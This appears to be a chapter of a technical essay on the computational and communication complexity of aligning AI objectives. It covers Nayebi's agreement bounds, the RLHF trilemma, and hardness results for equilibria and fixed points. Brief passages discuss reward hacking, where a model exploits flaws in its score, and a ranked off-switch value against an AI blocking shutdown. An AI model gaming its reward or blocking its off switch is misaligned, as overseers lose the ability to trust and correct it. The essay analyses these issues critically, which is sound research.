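Every player so far could compute or observe its own objective, but the people who decide how an AI system should behave often can't, because each knows only part of what makes a response helpful or safe. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must tell one another before their estimates agree, and finds a difficulty unrelated to gradients or fixed points.

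### The agreement model

The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has D possible *states*. When human raters judge a chatbot, a state might be a conversation and a record of the tools the chatbot used. The objective assigns every state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent begins with a *prior* (its initial probabilities for the states) and private information that rules some states out.

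The agents then announce their expected scores, and every announcement lets the others rule out more states. Suppose a response scores 1 if it is both medically accurate and legal, and 0 otherwise. A doctor knows whether it is accurate, a lawyer knows whether it is legal, and both start by thinking the four combinations are equally likely. If the response is accurate, the doctor announces ½. The lawyer can infer from this that it is accurate, and announces 1 if it is also legal and 0 if it isn't. The doctor adopts that number, so they agree after two messages.

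Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly hold different expectations. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) worked out how much they must communicate to get close. Nayebi extends this to many objectives and to agents whose priors differ. If E_i is agent i's expected score after the last message, the agents succeed when

$$\Pr\big(|E_i - E_k| \le \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta$$

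for every pair of agents and every objective. Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between two estimates, and δ limits how often a pair may exceed it.

### What drives the lower bound

Nayebi's main result is that, for some choice of objectives, states and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), derives this from a simple example in which each agent holds a private number and the score depends on their sum. With two agents, neither can pin down the score without learning about the other's number, and halving ε costs about one more bit. With M unrelated objectives, the agents must do this M times. The proof then adds up the cost for every pair of agents, which gives the factor N².

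That last step is questionable, because one message can serve many pairs. Suppose 100 agents hold numbers between 0 and 1, the score is their average, and ε = 0.01. One agent could act as coordinator. The other 99 would send it their numbers, rounded to eight binary digits, and it would send each of them the average, rounded the same way. All the estimates would then be within 0.01 of one another, after 1,584 bits of communication. The expression N² log₂(1/ε) comes to about 66,000. Doubling the number of agents also quadruples that expression, but only roughly doubles the bits sent through the coordinator. The published bound could still hold, since it requires only that some hard case exist, but the factor N² needs a case where the agents can't pool their messages like this.

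### Communication instead of computation

PPAD-hardness concerns the time needed to solve a problem whose full description is in one place, whereas the obstacle in Nayebi's model is that the information is spread among the agents. The bound therefore holds even for agents with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as PPAD ≠ P. Convexity doesn't remove the obstacle either. An average is a linear function, one of the easiest kinds to optimize, but an agent still can't compute it without the other agents' numbers.

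The bound is also much milder than PPAD-hardness in that it grows only polynomially. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring constants. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable follows only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, as in his extreme case of a separate objective for every state.

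Even 8 megabytes would be a lot if people had to supply it one judgement at a time. If all 100 agents were people and each judgement conveyed one bit, each person would have to make about 660,000 judgements, which would take 11,000 hours at one a minute. With the coordinator from the averaging example, each person would send 8,000 bits, which would take about 130 hours. But a language model learns from trillions of tokens of human writing before any rater scores its responses. Much of the information the agents need to share may already be in that text, where it is easier to get than from individual judgements.

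### Algorithms and their costs

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement. For each objective, the agents exchange expectations until they have enough information to construct a common prior. They then adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method. The total number of messages is at most on the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term accounts for the common prior. The second starts from Aaronson's bound for N agents, which is N³/(εδ)² if messages may have to pass through every agent in turn. To keep the total risk of failure below δ across all pairs and objectives, each pair's risk must shrink to about δ/(MN²), which multiplies Aaronson's bound by M²N⁴. Handling the M objectives one at a time adds another factor of M. The overall bound stays the same if agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers.

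With D = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the costs are:

| | Lower bound (bits) | Algorithm's bound (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objectives, 10 agents | 3,300 | 10¹⁴ |
| 20 objectives, 10 agents | 6,600 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 objectives, 20 agents | 13,300 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matching, but that is true only in a limited sense. For a restricted class of methods, he proves a stronger lower bound that includes D:

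$$MN^2\big[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big].$$

ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. In this class, a single bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents must construct a common prior in a prescribed way. The first terms of the two bounds then match if ν is constant, but the algorithm's bound also has a second term, which makes up almost all of the total in the table. The first term dominates when D is very large. If every possible response of a language model counts as a state, even a total proportional to D is far too large to be feasible.

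The number of messages needed can depend heavily on what the agents send. Aaronson gives a two-agent example in which announcing expectations takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different method takes only two messages of about 1/ε bits each. At ε = 0.01, the first method takes almost 10,000 messages and the second takes two of about 100 bits each.

### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't calculate exact expectations over a huge set of states, so in Nayebi's version for limited agents, they estimate these expectations by sampling. To interpret a message, an agent simulates what the sender would have said in various states, which means simulating how the sender interpreted earlier messages, and so on. The number of samples multiplies with each message, so the running time is exponential in D, N and M. Part of the exponent is proportional to M²N⁷, so doubling the number of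 objectives, M, quadruples that part.

Nayebi works out one case with two agents, one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances (ε = δ = ½). The agents must also be hard for an observer to distinguish from ideal reasoners. Under these conditions, the bound on the number of sampling and scoring operations has about 19 trillion digits. The guarantee for this method is therefore useless in practice, but a better method might need far fewer operations.

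Nayebi proves that sampling methods of this type need exponentially many samples in the worst case. If two priors differ only on a rare event, the agents need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference, and ν can be as small as e^(−D). He concludes that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its score, is inevitable somewhere in a large set of states.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that sampling can miss a rare disagreement but not that training will find and exploit it. When ν is that small, two agents with the same information already agree to any ordinary tolerance, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the priors barely differ. Rare events can still matter a great deal for safety, and Nayebi notes that an objective can be defined to focus on them.

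### Fewer objectives, or ranked ones

Nayebi's main advice is to keep the list of objectives short. A coding assistant, for instance, might need to agree with its users only about correct code, clear documentation and a few security rules. Developers could also delegate some decisions, or introduce objectives gradually instead of specifying everything in advance. When D is large, he recommends testing mainly the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

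In a lecture with almost the same title, Nayebi (2025) argues against trying to write down all of human ethics, because values depend too much on culture and context for people to reach a consensus. He expects brain–computer interfaces to face the same barrier, because a faster connection would shorten the time each bit takes without reducing the number of bits the agents need to exchange.

He proposes starting from a small, ranked set of values that keeps an AI system under human control, for example by ensuring people can switch it off. With a strict ranking, unlike a weighted sum, no reward for completing a task can make up for blocking the off switch.

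Ranking the objectives doesn't reduce communication by itself, since the agents must still agree on every one. Lower objectives also rarely affect the decision when scores are continuous, because they matter only when the options tie exactly on everything ranked above them. The top objectives therefore work best as pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the off switch still works.

A weighted sum would reduce communication if everyone had already accepted the weights. In the averaging example, each agent could send one weighted total instead of M separate numbers. But the agents would agree only on the total, and could still disagree about how safe or helpful a response was.

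### Is agreement the right requirement?

People often act together without agreeing on every estimate. They vote, appoint someone to decide, or accept a rule they would not have chosen. Nayebi replies that the model can also describe agreement about actions, if an objective scores 1 when an action is the best one and 0 otherwise. This helps when people reach the same decision for different reasons, but it doesn't cover a vote, where the losing side accepts the decision while still thinking it wrong.

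Another objection is that the model's agents are perfectly rational and cooperative, while people and language models are neither. Nayebi treats this as a strength, because if agreement is difficult for ideal agents, it should be at least as difficult for real ones. This argument works if real agents must meet the same standard on the same hard cases, but it has little bearing on a developer who needs only a rough consensus on familiar questions.

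A more basic problem is that all the agents share the same scoring functions. They disagree only because they have different information or different priors, so if they all knew the true state, they would give it the same score. Many disputes about AI would remain even if everyone knew the relevant facts. For example, two people can know everything relevant about a response and still disagree about whether it is offensive. The model's state could include people's attitudes, and the score could be, say, the share of people the response offends. The agents would then agree on a fact about public opinion, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

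### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a stronger claim about RLHF. They argue that no method can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and run in polynomial time. They say in the abstract that they prove this, and that achieving the first two for a global population takes on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the "context dimensionality". However, the paper is best read as proposing a conjecture, because it states the trilemma only informally and asserts its bounds without deriving them. In the limitations section, they call these bounds "complexity sketches".

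The definitions don't obviously support the conjecture either. Sahoo and colleagues call a policy ε-representative if the learned estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the true average. If people's scores lie between 0 and 1, then by a standard inequality, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. About 87,500 people are enough to do this for a million policies at once. Sahoo and colleagues say that 10 million to 100 million samples are needed.

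An average also can't show the problem that motivates the paper, which is that a model may neglect minorities. If 51% of people give a policy a score of 1 and the rest give it 0, the definition counts the policy as perfectly representative with an estimate of 0.51.

Robustness means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over random disturbances, the policy's average value stays above some minimum. For δ = 0.001, a policy that passes about 3,000 random trials without a failure meets this standard with 95% confidence. Checking a policy is easier than finding a good one. The definition doesn't require protection against the worst possible disturbance, which could be much harder.

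A model that gives the same polite refusal to every prompt is trivially representative, tractable and robust if the minimum acceptable value is low enough. It takes little compute to build, a survey can estimate its average value, and changing the prompt doesn't change its response. A correct theorem would therefore need to assume that the minimum is high enough to require useful answers.

One of the bounds also has the population size in its denominator, if n means what it means elsewhere in the paper. The bound would then fall as the population grew, which is the opposite of what Sahoo and colleagues argue.

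The practical concerns behind the trilemma don't depend on any of this. Sahoo and colleagues point out that developers often collect judgements from a few thousand similar people, partly because they agree with each other more. Adding more people from the same group would not correct that bias, but a more varied sample could. They also suggest narrowing the goal, for example to about 30 core values based on human rights and about 100 realistic tests of robustness. Like Nayebi's short lists, this would make the task smaller, but someone would have to choose which values and threats to leave out.

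## What an approximate fixed point guarantees

The guarantee that a tolerance of ε provides depends on what ε measures. When it measures the difference between two estimates, a small ε means that they nearly match. In the other cases, ε measures the size of a gradient, the distance an update moves a point, or the score a player could still gain.

| Balance | Guarantee at tolerance ε | What may still be wrong |
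|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or MGDA | Some weighted average of the gradients is shorter than ε | A distant setting may be better on every objective |
| Safety cap with a bounded multiplier | Small changes to the model barely lower the penalised loss | The model may exceed the cap |
| Preference game over response probabilities | No rival policy wins more than ½ + ε of comparisons | The policy may do badly on rare prompts |
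| Separate players with convex losses | No player can lower its loss by more than ε | Every exact equilibrium may be far away |
| Attacker and defender networks | Neither player gains much to first order | A large change may help a player a lot |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | No player gains more than ε on average by switching to one fixed action | A single model from the run may be far from any balance |
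| Agreement among people and AI systems | Estimates usually differ by at most ε | The shared estimate may be wrong |

The preference game's guarantee is one of the strongest here because it covers every rival policy, however different, while a stationary point's guarantee covers only small changes.

### Barely moving and being close

An update can barely move a point that is very far from any balance. Take the map

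$$F(x) = \min(1,\ x + 0.001)$$

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its only fixed point is 1, yet it moves 0 by just 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.001, every point in the interval counts as an approximate fixed point, including 0, which is as far from the balance as possible.

Training losses can behave in the same way. If a loss slopes downward at 0.001 over a distance of 1,000, it falls by 1, but every setting on that slope counts as stationary at a tolerance of 0.001. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that there are no better settings further on.

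Small movement does imply closeness to the fixed point if the update shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some c below 1. A point at distance d from the fixed point then lands within cd of it, so the update must move the point by at least (1 − c)d. If the update moves the point by at most ε, then d is at most ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.9, d is at most 10ε. The map above has no such bound, because it keeps most pairs of points exactly as far apart as before.

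Games have the same problem. Suppose two AI agents can each share their data or withhold it. Withholding raises an agent's own payoff by 0.001 and lowers the other's by 0.5. If both share, each earns 0.9, and if both withhold, each earns 0.401. Both agents sharing is an approximate equilibrium at ε = 0.001, but the only exact equilibrium is for both to withhold. A developer might well prefer the approximate one, but longer or more precise training could lead both agents away from it and lower each one's payoff by about 0.5.

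### Getting near a true equilibrium

Finding a point close to an exact equilibrium is harder than finding one that is merely difficult to improve on. With three or more players, every exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, so a computer can't write one down in full. Even very simple updates can have irrational fixed points. For example, the only fixed point of 1/(1 + x) between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

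Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* for exact problems of this kind. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, describes its defining task as finding an exact solution of x = F(x), where a circuit of arithmetic operations computes F. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. They also proved that restricting the circuit to piecewise-linear operations, such as weighted sums, minimums and maximums, reduces the class to PPAD.

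When a circuit can multiply, its description can be short even though guaranteeing that an approximate fixed point is close to an exact one requires an extremely small tolerance. For example, a circuit that starts from ½ and squares it ten times produces about 10⁻³⁰⁸. If the map above used that number instead of 0.001, it would move 0 by only 10⁻³⁰⁸, but its only fixed point would still be at 1. A hundred squarings would produce a number with more zeros after the decimal point than any computer could store. Halving is a piecewise-linear operation, and a hundred halvings produce only about 10⁻³⁰, which is easy to write down.

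Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that even a rough approximation of an exact equilibrium can be hard to find. Estimating a single probability in some exact equilibrium to within any fixed error below ½ is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. When they wrote, this problem was not known even to be in NP.

Automated advertising shows the gap between finding approximate and exact solutions. In one system, software keeps each bidder within its budget by choosing how often the bidder enters auctions. Finding approximately balanced participation rates is PPAD-complete at a small fixed error. Shimizu proves that finding exact rates is FIXP-complete, even when each item attracts at most three bids.

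Developers rarely need exact equilibria, so FIXP-hardness does not in itself prevent training. The hardness matters if someone uses a theorem about exact equilibria to argue that a trained model is safe. For instance, Self-RedTeam's safety theorem applies to an exact equilibrium, and a nearly stationary pair of networks may be far from one.

### Stationary, locally best and globally best

Even an exact stationary point may be a poor solution. Consider the loss

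$$f(\theta) = \tfrac14\theta^4 + \tfrac13\theta^3 - \theta^2, \qquad f'(\theta) = \theta(\theta-1)(\theta+2).$$

The loss has zero slope at 0, 1 and −2. At 0 the loss is zero, a local peak. At 1 it is about −0.42, and no small change can lower it. At −2 it is about −2.67, its lowest value anywhere. Gradient descent ends at 1 if it starts from 0.1, ends at −2 if it starts from −0.1, and stays at 0 if it starts exactly there.

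The curvature at each point distinguishes the peak from the two valleys when there is one parameter, but checking whether a point is a local minimum can be hard when there are many. Suppose two parameters, x and y, can't be negative and the loss is x² + y² − 3xy. At the origin both slopes are zero, and raising either parameter alone raises the loss. But raising both equally lowers it, since the loss is then −x². With n parameters, the only combination that lowers the loss when raised could be any of about 2ⁿ. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether such a point is a local minimum is NP-hard.

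Random noise in training often pushes a model off a peak or saddle where the loss curves clearly downwards in some direction. But the noise does not guarantee that the model ends up in the deepest valley, which is NP-hard to find in general.

### Harms that an average conceals

Keeping an average within a tolerance does little to limit rare events. Suppose a harmful response scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the model responds harmfully once in 1,000 cases, so its average score is 0.001. A guarantee that the average is within 0.05 of zero allows this model, but it also allows one that responds harmfully once in 20 cases. At a million conversations a day, the first model would still produce 1,000 harmful responses.

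A tighter tolerance would help, but it requires much more computation. The worst-case number of gradient descent steps grows in proportion to 1/ε², which rises from 400 to 4 million when ε falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. Counting each harm as 100 instead of 1 doesn't avoid the extra steps. Equilibrium theorems usually assume scores between 0 and 1, and dividing every score by 100 to meet that condition also divides the tolerance by 100.

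Averaging over a narrower set of cases is often better. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of all prompts, and all the harm comes from 1% of prompts. The model then responds harmfully to 10% of that group, which a 5% cap on the group would rule out. But the developer must know which prompts to include.

An approximate equilibrium in which an attacker may switch to any prompt gives better protection than a stationary point of two networks, which can leave a prompt that always causes harm. The equilibrium rules out such a prompt because the attacker could gain almost 1 by sending it every time.

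### What makes an equilibrium stable

"Stable" can mean that an equilibrium survives a small change in the objectives, or that training returns to it after a small disturbance. The *index* of an equilibrium helps separate these meanings. Kontogiannis and colleagues explain that an equilibrium with index +1 or −1 persists, perhaps slightly shifted, when the payoffs change a little, but that under many learning rules only one with index +1 can attract all nearby play.

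The index is easiest to see for a smooth map F from [0,1] to itself. Plot F together with the diagonal line on which F(x) = x. The graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Where it crosses downwards, the index is +1, and where it crosses upwards, the index is −1. In a typical case the crossings alternate, beginning and ending with a downward one, so the indices add up to +1. Near an upward crossing, F pushes points away on both sides. In more dimensions, the index of a fixed point p is the sign of a determinant:

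$$\operatorname{ind}(p) = \operatorname{sign}\det\big(I - DF(p)\big),$$

where DF(p) is the matrix of F's slopes at p and I is the identity matrix.

In the stag hunt, both hunting the stag and both hunting hares have index +1. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 1/8, so that the stag and the hare are equally attractive. Let p and q be the two hunters' probabilities. If each adjusts in proportion to the gain from choosing the stag, the update near this equilibrium is

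$$F(p,q) = \big(p + \eta(8q-1),\ q + \eta(8p-1)\big).$$

The determinant is −64η², so the index is −1. If both probabilities rise slightly above 1/8, each hunter has a reason to choose the stag more often, and play moves away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium still persists when payoffs change. If the stag were worth 10 instead of 8, the equilibrium probability would shift from 1/8 to 1/10.

An index of +1 doesn't ensure that training returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance. For descent-ascent on the game xy, the determinant at the origin is η², so the index is +1, yet the players spiral away from it. The index is only a first test of stability, but even finding an equilibrium that passes it can be hard. The stricter version of End-of-the-Line, which accepts only the end of a path, defines the class *PPADS*. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in September 2026 that finding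 an exact equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, links equilibria into paths whose two ends have opposite indices. It starts at an artificial point that counts as having index −1, so it always ends at an equilibrium of index +1, but it can take exponentially many steps.

Another way to find an equilibrium with a positive index is to start with players who choose at random and gradually reduce their mistakes. For almost every game, following the resulting curve until the mistakes vanish leads to an equilibrium of index +1. This resembles lowering the randomness of a model's choices during training. But a fast method for following the curve in every game would also solve the PPADS-complete problem quickly.

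All of this concerns exact equilibria. If a graph dips just below the diagonal and comes back up, it has two crossings of opposite index very close together, and a nearly fixed point between them could approximate either one. Kontogiannis and colleagues note that a rough approximation generally isn't enough to determine the index. A developer who finds an approximate equilibrium must still disturb it and continue training to see whether the system returns to it.

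### Choosing among equilibria

A developer usually wants a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that finding a Nash equilibrium with at least a given payoff is NP-hard in two-player games. But if both players can follow a shared signal and the game is written as a payoff table, linear programming can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

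Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a simple construction that proves many such results at once. It turns any logical formula into a two-player game with a default option. Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium, but it gives them low payoffs. Another equilibrium exists only if some assignment makes the formula true, and both players then earn far more. Deciding whether a better equilibrium exists therefore requires deciding whether the formula can be made true. Even approximating the best total payoff among exact equilibria would require distinguishing these two cases.

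Finding an arbitrary equilibrium is not hard in quite this way. Shimizu describes an auction model in which software scales down each bidder's bids to keep the bidder within budget. Finding some equilibrium of that model is PPAD-complete, but finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard.

### How coarse the tolerance must be

Allowing a fixed tolerance ε makes two-player games much easier, at least in theory. Suppose each player has N options and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² options.

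To see why, take an exact equilibrium, draw k options at random from each player's mixture, and let each player choose uniformly among its own draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one option's payoff against the opponent's draws differs from its original payoff by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are 2N options in total, so some set of draws keeps every payoff within ε/2 if

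$$k > \frac{2\ln(4N)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every option drawn was a best reply at the exact equilibrium. Its payoff has fallen by at most ε/2, and no alternative's payoff has risen by more than ε/2, so no player can gain more than ε by switching. Checking all possible sets of draws takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps, ignoring constants. For a fixed ε, this is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential.

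Each player's payoff in the sampled equilibrium is also within ε/2 of its original payoff. The same search can therefore find an approximate equilibrium whose safety score is nearly as high as that of any exact equilibrium. Allowing a tolerance thus helps with selecting an equilibrium too, but the search is too large to run in practice. With 1,000 options and ε = 0.5, the bound requires 67 draws per player, which gives each player about 10¹⁰⁷ possible mixtures.

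Much faster methods exist for very loose tolerances. One that reaches ε = ½ takes three steps:

1. Player 1 picks any option A.
2. Player 2 picks a best reply B to option A.
3. Player 1 finds a best reply C to option B, then chooses A or C with probability ½ each.

Player 1 plays a best reply half the time, so it can gain at most ½ by switching. Player 2's choice is a best reply whenever player 1 plays A, so player 2 can also gain at most ½.

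Better polynomial-time methods reached about 0.339 in 2008 and one third in 2023. Deng and colleagues give about 0.3095 as the current best for two players, from October 2026 work by Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li. This guarantee is still weak, because a player earning 0.69 might be able to earn 1 by changing its choice. If the score were the share of safe responses, 31% could be unsafe when a different policy could make them all safe.

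Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proves that at some fixed tolerance the problem takes nearly N^(log N) steps, under a standard assumption called PPAD-ETH. If the assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach arbitrarily small tolerances, and Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search is close to optimal at the tolerance in the theorem. The theorem doesn't settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a tolerance such as 0.2, which is below the best polynomial-time guarantee but may be above the tolerance where the hardness begins.

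*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the comparison to tolerances that shrink as the game grows. The search remains nearly optimal as long as the tolerance ε is well above 1/√N, so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Earlier techniques had shown only that the exponent must roughly double. Golowich obtained the results with the AI model GPT-5.6-sol ultra.

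The proof compresses a network of many small players into a game between two large ones. Each large player names a block of the small players and states their choices. The usual construction gives both blocks the same size t. With m small players on each side, two random blocks share only about t²/m links, so the payoffs that matter become tiny. Golowich makes one block much larger than the other and restricts the choices available to the large player who names it. The payoffs then shrink only to about t/√m. For m = 1 million and t = 100, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants, so the game is hard at a tolerance ten times as large.

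The classical polynomial-time methods guarantee a tolerance of only 1 − 1/k for k players, which is 0.9 for ten. The hardness theorem of Deng and colleagues rests on the fact that if, for every fixed number of players, some polynomial-time method reached a tolerance as loose as 0.99, then some polynomial-time method would also reach one as tight as 0.01 for two players.

The proof turns a game G into a larger game in which almost every player loses. Each player submits a list of action combinations from G, one for each of t rounds. In every round, a filter scores the combinations against the current mix of submissions and cuts the weight of low-scoring lists until a fraction q of the weight at the start of that round remains. A player earns 1 if its list keeps its full weight to the end, and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the average payoff is at most about 0.005.

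If no round's mix gives an approximate equilibrium of G, a player could list the highest-scoring combination in each round and almost certainly keep its full weight. Every player could then gain nearly 1. So if play in the larger game meets even a tolerance as loose as 0.99, at least one round's mix must give an approximate equilibrium of G.

### Letting some conditions fail

Two-player games are unusual in having a quasi-polynomial method at every fixed tolerance. *Generalised circuits*, which many hardness proofs use, have no such method unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. In these circuits, each variable takes a value between 0 and 1, gates relate the values by operations such as copying, adding and comparing, and the connections may form loops. Setting every variable to ½ satisfies every gate at a tolerance of ½, and until recently nobody had a fast method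 for any smaller fixed tolerance.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) show in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the problem is PPAD-complete at every fixed tolerance below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time at 1/6 or above. They also point out that a solution at one tolerance may not be a solution at a looser one. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is satisfied at a tolerance of 1/6, because 0.18 is too large to count as 0. At a tolerance of 0.2, the input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8.

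Another way to relax the problem is to let some gates fail completely. The *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, proposed by Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, states that the problem stays PPAD-hard at some fixed tolerance even if a small fixed share of the gates may fail. In the version that Anagnostides and colleagues use, the failing gates may be anywhere in the circuit. The name refers to the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP, which implies that it is NP-hard even to find an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses of a satisfiable formula.

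OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture's original, stronger form in a preprint dated September 2026, *The PCP-for-PPAD Conjecture*. In this form, the new circuit is only slightly longer than the problem it encodes. That small increase in length matters for results such as Golowich's, which assume both the conjecture and PPAD-ETH.

The conjecture also has consequences for markets. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) studies a mechanism that could assign N students to N rooms. Each student gets the same amount of artificial money to buy chances of getting each room, and the problem is to find prices at which demand matches supply. If each student rates every room at one of two values, a fast method finds an exact solution. With the three values 0, ½ and 1, the problem is PPAD-complete when the error must be below a constant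 divided by N. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, the problem is also PPAD-hard when the allowed error is a small constant that doesn't shrink as N grows.

Circuits become easy to solve when more than one fifth of the gates are allowed to fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time method for any such share, which combines two strategies. The first sets every variable to 0, apart from the fixed constants. This satisfies all the gates with two variable inputs, so only the other gates can fail. The second lets about a quarter of the two-input gates fail, which breaks the circuit into small pieces that can be solved one at a time. If 80 of 100 gates have two inputs, each strategy fails on about 20 gates, and with any other split, one of them fails on fewer.

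The same approach works for games in which each player has a few options and is affected by at most two others. It finds choices that leave about three quarters of the players with almost nothing to gain by switching, but the remaining quarter may still have much to gain. If one of those remaining players represents safety, the result is useless to the developer.

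## Conditions that make a balance easy to find

A developer who doesn't want to accept a looser balance can hope that the objectives have structure that makes a balance easier to find. Smoothness, a limit L on how fast the slopes change, is enough for gradient descent to find a stationary point of one objective in about 1/ε² steps, but it doesn't make every min-max problem easy. It makes the slopes at nearby points similar without ensuring that following them leads to a balance. In the contests that Bernasconi and colleagues study, the function and its slopes change at a rate of at most 1, and finding a stationary point can still take exponentially many queries. Kalavasis and colleagues prove hardness at very high precision even with one variable per player.

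### Monotone games

The most useful extra condition concerns direction. Let z list all the players' parameters, and let ξ(z) again be the update field, which lists each player's slope of its own loss. The game is *monotone* if

$$\big(\xi(z)-\xi(z')\big)\cdot(z-z') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all permitted } z, z'.$$

With a single loss, ξ is the gradient and the condition is ordinary convexity.

Suppose player x has the loss ½ax² + bxy and player y has the loss ½ay² + cxy. Then ξ = (ax + by, ay + cx). If z and z′ differ by (u, v), the left-hand side is

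$$a(u^2+v^2) + (b+c)\,uv.$$

The product uv ranges from −(u² + v²)/2 to (u² + v²)/2, so the game is monotone exactly when a ≥ |b + c|/2. If the coupling is zero-sum (b = −c), the cross terms cancel and the game is monotone for any a ≥ 0. The game xy is an example of this case with a = 0.

Convexity of each loss in its own variable is a weaker condition than monotonicity, requiring only a ≥ 0. Take a = 1 and b = c = 3, with both variables between −1 and 1. Each player faces a convex problem, but the game has three separate balances, at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). It therefore isn't monotone, because the balances of a monotone game always form a convex set. Finding a balance is still easy in this example because b = c gives the game a potential, so monotonicity is not the only condition that makes a game easy.

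The imitation game is the serious example where convexity is not enough. With one parameter per player, it is monotone exactly when the slope of the map F stays between −3 and 1. The cubic map used earlier, on which descent on the summed losses got stuck, falls outside this range, with slopes from −3.8 to 1.6. With any number of parameters, the game is monotone if F never moves two points further apart, because the left-hand side of the definition is then at least 2(‖u‖ − ‖v‖)². An imitation game can therefore be hard only if F moves some pair of points further apart.

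A zero-sum contest is monotone if its objective is convex in x and concave in y, because the cross terms cancel. Bernasconi and colleagues note that some methods solve these *convex-concave* problems with a number of queries polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/ε). Preference games and safety caps have this form when training can set the response probabilities directly. If the convexity or concavity condition holds for only one player, as with a safety cap when training adjusts network weights, finding a local solution is still feasible at moderate precision.

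### How extragradient works

In a monotone game, a step against ξ never points away from a balance, but it can point sideways. In the game xy it always points exactly sideways, which is why plain gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards. Extrapolation, the rule that takes a trial step first, is better known as the *extragradient* method, and G. M. Korpelevich proved in 1976 that it converges in all monotone problems. Starting from (1, 0) with step size 0.1, it works like this:

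1. The slope for x is 0 and the slope for y is 1, so the trial step leads to (1, 0.1).
2. At the trial point, the slope for x is 0.1 and the slope for y is 1.
3. The players return to (1, 0) and step with these new slopes, which takes them to (0.99, 0.1).

The players end up closer to the balance than they started. A plain step would have stopped at the trial point, which is further away than the start. The trial step lets player x respond to where its opponent is going, so x starts to retreat one step earlier.

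The same calculation works in general. If no limits on the parameters interfere, w is the trial point, z⁺ is the next point and z* is a balance, then

$$\|z^+-z^*\|^2 \le \|z-z^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\xi(w)\cdot(w-z^*) - \eta^2(1-\eta^2L^2)\,\|\xi(z)\|^2.$$

Under monotonicity, the middle term never increases the distance, and the last term reduces it whenever η is below 1/L. With η = 1/(√2 L) and a starting distance of D, adding up these reductions shows that the length of ξ drops below ε within 4L²D²/ε² steps. On xy, that step size brings the players 100 times closer to the balance in 33 steps.

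Plain gradient steps also work if the game is *strongly* monotone, meaning that the left-hand side of the definition is at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some positive μ. With a step size of μ/L², each step multiplies the squared distance from the balance by at most 1 − μ²/L².

### The Minty condition

The extragradient argument uses monotonicity only to compare other points with the one balance z*. So it needs only a point z* with

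$$\xi(z)\cdot(z-z^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } z.$$

This is the *Minty condition*, named after George Minty's work in the 1960s. A single loss can satisfy it without being convex. For example, the loss x²/(1 + x²) bends downwards once x is more than about 0.58 from zero, but it always rises as x moves away from zero. A loss with two separate valleys fails the condition, because descent from different starting points leads to different valleys.

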